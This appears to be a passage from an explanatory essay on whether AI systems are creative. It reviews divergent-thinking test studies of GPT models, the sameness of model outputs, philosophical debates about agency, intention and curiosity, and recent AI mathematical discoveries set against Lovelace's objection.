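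Trained raters usually score originality, for example from 1 to 5. They may also rate usefulness and surprise, which brings the test close to Boden's three criteria. A cheaper method uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the company they keep in a large body of text. If $u$ is the list for the object and $v$ the list for the answer, the semantic distance between them is

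$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is close to 1 for words that appear in similar contexts, so their distance is close to 0.

Suppose someone answers that a brick can be part of a wall, a paperweight or, once heated, a bed warmer. With invented ratings and cosines, the scores might be:

| Use for a brick | Originality | Usefulness | Surprise | Cosine | Distance | Category |
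|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a wall | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Building |
| Paperweight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Holding things in place |
| Bed warmer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Heating |

Flexibility is the number of categories divided by the number of answers, here 3/3, or 1. If the answers had been a paperweight, a doorstop and a bookend, all three would belong to one category, holding something in place, and flexibility would drop to 1/3.

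Semantic distance doesn't distinguish clever ideas from nonsense, so "use a brick as an opinion" might score very well. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, semantic distance had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, so the two methods only partly measure the same thing.

### GPT-3 against 42 students

Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, compared GPT-3 with 42 University of Amsterdam students, using answers the students had given in earlier research. Both the students and GPT-3 had to list uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. The students had two minutes for each object and answered in Dutch. GPT-3, prompted for nine or ten uses, answered in English over 144 runs.

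The team first helped GPT-3 by trying different versions of the model, prompts and settings, and keeping those that produced the most valid and creative answers. The final prompt explained what makes an idea creative, while the students were just asked for as many creative uses as possible. The temperature was between 0.65 and 0.80, and two other settings made GPT-3 less likely to repeat itself.

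The team translated the students' answers and removed stock phrases such as "Use a tin can to", which were more common in GPT-3's answers. Two trained judges then rated the answers without knowing which came from GPT-3. After the team discarded invalid answers, 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3 remained.

The students scored higher for originality and semantic distance, and had a borderline lead on surprise. GPT-3 scored higher for usefulness, and this gap was about three times as large as the one in originality. In both groups, more original answers tended to be less useful (correlations of −0.56 and −0.61), so GPT-3 may have given safer answers rather than simply worse ones. Stevenson and colleagues judged the students more creative because researchers usually give originality more weight.

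The published examples for the tin can are consistent with this reading. One student suggested a mirror, a key ring made from the clip and "a reminder of Andy Warhol", the artist who painted soup cans. GPT-3 suggested a herb garden, a wind chime, candle holders, a miniature Zen garden, a robot and a night light, all of which would suit a craft website.

The students also scored higher on flexibility, which the team measured only for the tin can. GPT-3's flexibility varied more from run to run. Temperature did not explain the variation, though the range of temperatures was too narrow to rule out an effect. The study was a pilot, given its small number of students and its translated answers. Stevenson and colleagues expected GPT-3 to catch up on this task soon.

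### The average person and the best answers

Koivisto and Grassini tested three chatbots in the spring of 2023: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai, which used GPT-3 technology. They compared the chatbots with 256 people recruited through Prolific, who had 30 seconds each to think of uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Each chatbot took the test 11 times. The researchers had the chatbots give about as many ideas as people typically did. They also limited the chatbots to three words per idea, because people's answers were short.

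Six raters, who did not know that any answers came from a machine, gave the chatbots an average of 2.91 out of 5 and people 2.47. For the best answer in each attempt, the averages were 3.61 and 3.18. Some of the gap came from poor human answers. In 7% of attempts, a person's best answer scored below 2, while a chatbot's never did. The chatbots still led when the researchers left out the weakest people.

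The paper's title emphasises the best humans. People gave the top answer in six of the eight comparisons (four scored by raters, four by semantic distance). But the study compared 256 people with only 33 chatbot sessions. If both groups had been equally good, a person would have given the top answer 89% of the time (256 out of 289), or in about seven of the eight comparisons. The result is therefore not evidence that the best people are more creative than the chatbots at their best.

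Thirty seconds also gives a person little time to think. A replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, reports that people given more time and better instructions do better against chatbots.

Other studies have mostly found that chatbots beat the average person. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 more original than 151 people on the AUT and two other tests, after allowing for the number of answers each gave. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and put the advantage in most comparisons at about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the average model result would beat between 69% and over 99% of people. The wide range suggests that the result depends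 heavily on the model, the instructions and the scoring.

### Whether scores are still rising

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave the AUT to 14 models in early 2025 and found no evidence of improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. All 14 beat the average person, with average percentiles between 66 and 78. On a set of five objects, GPT-4 averaged 3.22 for originality in March 2023, and the comparable figure in 2025 was 3.67. This difference could be chance, but a comparison with so few objects could easily have missed a real improvement.

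Haase and colleagues also report that only three of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores. These seem to be scores for whole lists of answers, since each model has either 56 or 112 scores. The researchers prompted the models for 100 uses at a time, and the average of a long list is rarely extreme, so the figure is weak evidence that models seldom produce a single outstanding idea.

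The largest comparison with people used a different test, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The score is the average semantic distance between the words, multiplied by 100. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and at a high temperature its average was higher than 72% of the individual human scores. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, scored lower than GPT-4.

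None of the models, which companies had released by June 2025, matched the average of the top half of people. On a bell curve, that average is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could beat three quarters of people and still fall short. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* reports a less favourable result for the machines, which did no better than people on average and had fewer of the very highest scores.

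In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Larger models generally chose more distant words, but the gains shrank as size increased. The same happened when the models wrote film plots.

### Answers from the training data

A model can do well on a creativity test by repeating answers from its training text. When Stevenson and colleagues tried other creativity tests on GPT-3, some answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. Haase and colleagues suspect that the AUT is especially common in training data, which might explain why the 14 models they tested scored similarly on it but very differently on the DAT.

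Their own experiment adds to the suspicion. They gave each model the DAT instructions with and without the test's name. Naming the test raised the models' average percentile from 53 to 60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49 to 78. A person who had never heard of the test would learn little from its name, but a model may have seen descriptions of it and high-scoring answers. One small model, however, did worse when the prompt named the test.

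Koivisto and Grassini reply that people may also be remembering uses they have come across. Someone who suggests using a brick as a paperweight, for example, has probably heard the idea before. Common answers should also score low on originality, and GPT-3 scored lower than the students on that measure even though its training text probably included the test. But a model's training text contains far more answers than any student has seen, including rare ones that raters would find original. Koivisto and Grassini therefore recommend new tests for which no answers exist yet.

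### What a high score means for a model

Even among people, divergent thinking predicts creativity only modestly. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and measures of creativity. Squaring this gives 0.07, so differences in divergent thinking account for about 7% of the differences in creativity. The test involves producing ideas, but creative work also requires choosing among them and developing the good ones.

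The link may not exist in models. People who can multiply large numbers in their heads are often good at other mathematics, but a pocket calculator is not. Similarly, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that psychologists designed these tests around human constraints, such as limited memory, which may not apply to a language model.

They also offer some evidence that the scores are meaningful. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the DAT, and its haikus, film synopses and very short stories also contained more varied ideas. However, they measured this variety by semantic distance too, so both results may reflect a wide-ranging vocabulary. In 2023, ChatGPT beat the average person on the AUT, but its stories failed most of the tests set by Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts.

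Automatic scoring is also a doubtful measure of creativity because deliberately bland answers can score as high as people's. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), one prompt told the models to give answers "as generic and unoriginal as possible" on the AUT. Their originality score was still 0.702, compared with 0.695 for people.

### Original answers that are all alike

The AUT compares an answer with the object, not with the model's earlier answers. Koivisto and Grassini noticed in a pilot that chatbots repeated answers between sessions, which is why they stopped at 11 sessions. On the DAT, 70% of GPT-4's lists included "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's included "ocean". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Detecting this repetition requires comparing several lists, just as detecting a GAN's lack of variety requires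 comparing several faces.

Repetition matters because originality can also mean rarity. Suppose 100 people take the AUT and only one suggests making a tin can into a miniature Zen garden. If 50 of them instead ask the same chatbot and it suggests the Zen garden to each, that rare answer becomes the most common one, although a rater who saw it once would give it the same mark as before.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* reports a milder version of this in an experiment where 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories and 600 others rated them. Access to one idea from GPT-4 raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers with low DAT scores gained most, while the highest scorers hardly benefited.

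Similarity among the stories rose by 10.7% of the range found among unaided stories when writers were offered one idea, and by 8.9% when they were offered five. The change was modest but went in the opposite direction from the ratings. The aided stories were about 5% closer to GPT-4's suggestions than unaided stories were, so the writers had evidently stayed close to the ideas they were offered.

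Using a different company's model may not make answers much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings of whole answers. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

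Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers are less dramatic than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models' answers are therefore unusually similar, but by less than the original comparison implied.

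In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They note that people have used this metaphor since antiquity and might choose it as often as the models did. Neither team had a usable set of human answers to check this against.

Wenger and Kenett did have one, for the AUT. They compared 102 people with seven models from seven different developers, using a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. For each object, they measured the distance between one respondent's whole set of answers and another's:

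| Respondents | Originality | Distance between respondents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Models, ordinary prompt | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Models told to be creative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Models told to be very creative and offered $200 | 0.754 | 0.576 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models matched people for originality, but their answers were much more alike than people's. Some of this similarity came from shared habits of phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap in variety between people and models shrank by about half but remained large. Human answers from an earlier study, collected before chatbots were widely used, varied even more. Answers from five versions of Meta's Llama were hardly more alike (0.441) than those from different companies' models (0.445).

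Prompts can reduce the sameness, and the most demanding one in the table closed about 42% of the gap with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors on 12 topics, telling them to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. It did not reliably increase the number of different ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar solutions, most of them involving digital technology.

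## Does it matter how a work was made?

The judges who rated GPT-3's uses for a tin can did not know which answers came from a machine, so they could score only the answers themselves. On the product view of creativity, that is enough, because a work that is new, valuable and surprising is creative no matter what made it. On the process view, the work must also have been made in the right way, so a machine could win every blind comparison and still not be creative.

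The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity distinguishes weak artificial creativity, where a program behaves as if it were creative, from strong artificial creativity, where the program really is creative. The entry credits several art and music programs with the weak kind. The dispute is about what strong creativity requires.

### The case for judging the work alone

*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes the psychologist Teresa Amabile's view that judges of creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (Colton, 2008) reports three reasons the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie gave for assessing programs this way. First, people usually judge human creativity by its results, so it is fair to judge programs by theirs. Second, the inner workings are hard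 to observe. Third, an inventive method is itself a kind of product, which judges can assess for novelty and value like any other.

Ritchie did want to know one thing about how a work was made, namely which works had guided the program's development. He called these the "inspiring set" and thought a program deserved little credit for reproducing them. By this standard, nobody can fully assess a GPT-3 poem without knowing what was in the model's training text.

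Boden is more cautious. Much of what machines produce meets her three criteria, but according to Pearson and colleagues, she credited computers in 2014 with only "apparent" creativity.

In a well-known counterexample, the philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone knocking over paints in a studio and accidentally making a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new, valuable and surprising, but the person has not been creative. This is a good objection to inferring a creative maker from one good work. The objection is weaker for a trained GAN, which can make another face from every new list of random numbers.

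Colton objects to the product view with a story about an art lover at an exhibition who sees two paintings of seemingly random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing how the artist feels about them and its position showing how close they are. The other artist says the dots really are random. The art lover wants the first painting but cannot remember which it is, and buys neither. Colton finds this reasonable, and many buyers would agree. Judges in a blind test would rate the paintings equal because they would not know about the difference that mattered to the art lover.

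### Agency and the Belamy portrait

The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes defend the best-known version of the process view. The main argument of Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To call something creative is to praise it.
2. Praise is appropriate only if someone is responsible for the result.
3. This kind of responsibility requires intentional agency, or acting on purpose.
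4. Therefore a work is creative only if it results, and not by accident, from someone's intentional agency.

Paul and Stokes support this with examples of how people talk. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and so does "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it". Someone who has to explain why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative will probably describe how he dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor. They also imagine a world whose inhabitants produce beautiful and useful things by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and they find no creativity in it. They admit that none of these arguments is conclusive alone.

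Pollock is a convenient example because his method is famous. Someone defending a poem might quote its best line without mentioning how it was written. The first premise is also open to doubt, since we admire a sunset without holding anyone responsible for it. The argument works only if "creative" is more like "brave", which credits a person, than like "beautiful".

Pearson and colleagues reply that the usage of "creative" has changed. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, with a similar rise in news coverage. They concede that some of the writers using it may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as a brush is a creative tool. Their better evidence is that several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions, so these philosophers have not simply mistaken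 a program for a person.

The Belamy portrait meets the agency condition because the people at Obvious chose the subject and kept eleven of the network's pictures. They could not foresee Edmond's face, but Gaut allows for that. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, quotes his remark that "serendipity is the skilful use of chance, not pure luck". Pearson and colleagues generally deny that people who build or prompt a large model intend its outputs, because these people cannot predict them. But they allow that people may intend the outputs of a small model that they both curate and use, as Obvious did.

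So the agency argument shows that the network was not creative, because it adjusted its parameters to improve a score that people had chosen, on pictures that people had collected. The argument does not show that the portrait is uncreative. *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) observes that creative programs generally cannot explain why they create without referring back to their designers' values and goals. The portrait's weakness is its lack of novelty, which judges can see without any theory of agency by comparing it with the faces from Barrat's network.

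### The intentions viewers see

The psychologist Mark Runco argued in 2023 that originality and effectiveness are no longer enough to define human creativity. In his view, human creativity also shows authenticity and intentionality. AI output lacks both, so he classes it as "artificial creativity" even when it is original and effective.

Elgammal's experiments show how hard it is to judge intention by looking. Viewers found CAN's pictures more intentionally composed than the Art Basel paintings, so if creativity requires intention, they saw stronger signs of it in the wrong set. A defender of the process view can accept this and conclude that blind tests cannot measure creativity. But then nobody can claim to see intention in a human painting either without knowing something about how the artist made it.

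Paul and Stokes also claim that people who call a product creative are assuming something about how it was made. The ratings fit this claim, but they are limited evidence because the statement that viewers rated already mentioned an artist. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a survey in which people who attributed more agency to a system also tended to attribute more creativity to it. Participants overwhelmingly called artificial systems "tools". The survey cannot show whether they denied the systems creativity because they saw no agency, or the reverse.

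Human artists often have only a loose idea of what they intend. Picasso reportedly said that to know what you are going to draw, you have to begin drawing. Gaut makes this a requirement in his "ignorance principle", which holds that creative people cannot know precisely, in advance, both what they will make and how they will make it.

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, looks for something between intention and accident. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even though the guitar has no intentions. He argues that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience tunes a songwriter like Neil Young, whose songs may come from his subconscious. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, accepts this middle category and gives the example of a houseplant growing towards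 a window, but thinks a creative process needs more than the plant has.

Authenticity is harder to define. Brainard's discussion of a sonnet in praise of cheese, which ChatGPT wrote on request, suggests one meaning, that a work reveals what its author values. A person's creative work can do this, but the sonnet is no evidence that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. GPT-3 was an even clearer case, since it praised science or called it nonsense depending on which character the prompt had it continue. By this standard, though, a good parody or a villain's speech might also seem inauthentic.

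### Art as something people do together

*Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), by the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, argues that art is an interaction between social agents, like a gift or a conversation, through which people communicate, share and display their status. In Hertzmann's view, computers are not social agents, because we feel no real empathy for their needs and no duty towards them. They therefore cannot be artists, however good their pictures are.

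This view explains why readers rated identical stories lower when a label named an AI as the author. If people read partly to meet someone, the label takes away part of their reason for reading. Brainard quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who describes a story as one person telling another, "This is the way it feels to me." Brainard also cites Colton's thought experiment about software that composes 10,000 symphonies in an hour. Experts would call each one a work of genius if a person had written it, but Colton predicts that the classical music world would take little interest.

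Hertzmann's conclusion is about art, but creativity is a wider category. People can find a proof ingenious without feeling a bond with the person who wrote it. His premise about computers also relies on people having treated assistants such as Siri and Alexa as interfaces to software. People may come to treat more fluent machines as companions, whether or not the machines are capable of friendship. Dennett feared something like this when he warned of counterfeit people.

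### Curiosity and who sets the goal

Brainard adds a condition that Paul and Stokes do not mention. The argument uses two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One follows a plan step by step, while the other has only a vague idea and tries things out to see what will work. Only the second is creative, because she is finding something out. Brainard generalises from this example:

1. Creative work always yields something worth knowing or understanding, which its maker did not have at the start.
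2. Creative people act partly in order to gain it, and that motive is curiosity.
3. Current AI models pursue only the goals that people give them, and it does not matter to them what they learn.
4. Therefore current AI models are not creative.

"Current" means the models of summer 2023, and some of the supporting evidence is now dated. Brainard relied partly on a report that GPT-4 lacked an "inner dialogue" and could not critically review its answers unless a user asked it to. ChatGPT's statement that it had no preferences was weak evidence from the start, because models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. GPT-3's output, for example, had included claims that it understood nonsense questions.

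In a recent example, Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

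Claude worked much more like the second carpenter, since it had no plan and had to discover which ideas worked. But both times it began because Sumner asked. That alone cannot disqualify it, because composers also write to commission and may become absorbed in a task they did not choose. Brainard's stronger point is that what a model learns does not matter to it. Claude's persistence does not refute this, since a system could search just as thoroughly without caring about the answer.

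### Whether a discriminator appreciates art

Colton wanted to judge software by its process without first settling what minds are. He proposed three conditions, skill, appreciation and imagination, which he compared to the legs of a tripod. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiches of other people's work. He thought we should call a program creative if we perceive all three in its behaviour. The programmer and the audience can also contribute to each leg.

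Colton applied the test to AARON, Harold Cohen's painting program. It had skill and imagination but no appreciation, because Cohen looked through its output each morning and decided what to keep. Colton was prepared to call another art program, NEvAr, creative. It could score its own pictures with a formula and breed new ones from the best.

A GAN's discriminator also scores pictures, and its scores shape what the generator makes next. If NEvAr's formula counts as appreciation, it is hard to see why a discriminator should not. There are three reasons for doubt, however:

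- A discriminator estimates whether a picture came from the training collection, which is a matter of likeness and not of merit. It would reject a masterpiece in an unfamiliar style.
- Its preferences fade as training succeeds. At the ideal end point, it gives every picture a probability of 1/2.
- It normally plays no part once training ends. Obvious, not the discriminator, picked the eleven Belamys.

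A discriminator has some of an expert's ability to recognise a genuine Old Master, but not a collector's ability to prefer one Old Master to another. CAN's discriminator also classified styles, which gave the generator styles to avoid, but it did not judge whether avoiding them improved the picture. Language models had a similar weakness in 2023, when the scores they gave short stories were almost unrelated to specialists' scores.

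A weakness of the tripod is that it measures how people perceive a program, which the program's makers can influence. Colton's team wrote the website of its own program, The Painting Fool, in the program's voice. Obvious did much the same with its motto that creativity isn't only for humans. Colton also thought a Turing-style test was the wrong way to judge paintings, and proposed asking people which works they would buy if they knew the origin of each. Christie's ran something close to that test in 2018, when it offered the portrait to bidders who knew that a GAN had made it.

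Pearson and colleagues treat the process only as evidence of creativity. In their view, calling something creative means inferring that it has a stable ability to produce new and valuable things other than by chance. A stated intention supports the inference, but so do repeated success, a suitable design and the capacity to adapt to obstacles. The account can therefore exclude the spilled paint without requiring consciousness. By the same standard, one essay spliced from eight drafts is poor evidence of an ability, and a chatbot that keeps suggesting the same "original" idea has less ability than any single answer suggests. The account is less useful for deciding what deserves praise, since something can have an ability and deserve no credit for using it.

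### Recombination in machines and people

Elgammal dismissed ordinary GAN pictures as "just repainting". Critics of language models often argue similarly that a model only recombines what was in its training data, and that recombining is not creating.

The second premise would disqualify many people. Brainard quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who says that creative people also "absorb the world" and generate remixes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which participants drew imaginary houses, people and animals. The people they drew generally had some version of a head, limbs and eyes. Boden counts combining familiar ideas as one of the three forms of creativity, so a combination should be judged by whether it is new and worth having.

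Human artists do differ from GANs. A portrait painter has looked at faces as well as portraits, while the Belamy network was trained only on portraits. A painter can also reject a style he has learned. Colton repeats a story about Willem de Kooning, who made a few exquisite drawings in the manner of the 19th-century painter Ingres and said that he would go crazy if he kept it up. An ordinary GAN is trained to keep producing such imitations. CAN's training pushed it away from known styles, but only because people had written that aim into its objective. The better complaint about these GANs is that they could not reject what they had learned for reasons of their own.

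### What remains of Lovelace's objection

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, take this to mean that a program can produce only what its memory or code already contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies several possible objections in her remark: that a machine cannot be original, surprise us, be spontaneous, or be an agent that deserves credit. Some of these objections have held up much better than others.

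In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with $n$ variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in a list requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value, and the task is to determine whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps, or roughly $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. The hypothesis held that the worst cases must take exponential time (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude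 on the presentation, and the proof exists in a form that the program Lean 4 can check. OpenAI independently reached a similar result with its own model.

This defeats the objection about originality. The model could not have retrieved the algorithm from its training text, because nobody had published one, and its engineers could not have programmed in steps they did not know. It may have combined known techniques, but so would a human mathematician who had read the 92 works cited in the paper. In Boden's terms, the result is new in human history, and it is plainly valuable. It also surprised people who understood the subject, which is a much higher standard than surprising someone throwing a die.

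*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude met a challenge in theoretical physics within about a month. Von Hippel, a former physicist, had deliberately chosen a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Claude's success was impressive, but Lovelace could have accepted it however difficult the calculation was, since she expected the Engine to carry out whatever people could specify.

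The objection about agency still stands. People built Claude, and they had been working on problems like 3-SAT for half a century before it existed. Nothing in the proof shows that the answer mattered to the model. But Lovelace's defenders used to credit a machine's ideas to its programmers, and here the programmers did not have the idea. Anyone who accepts Paul and Stokes's premises must now accept the awkward conclusion that a major discovery involved no creativity at the point where the idea appeared. That position is consistent, but it makes "creative" a poor word for describing who or what can solve new problems. The word is still useful for describing what many readers want from a poem, where they care who is speaking.

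The discovery shows that a machine can originate something, which Lovelace's followers had said no machine could do. It is not evidence that the systems of 2014 to 2022, such as DCGAN and GPT-3, ever did so. A program can check the 3-SAT proof, so the proof's value does not depend on anyone's taste, but no such check exists for a portrait or a newspaper essay.
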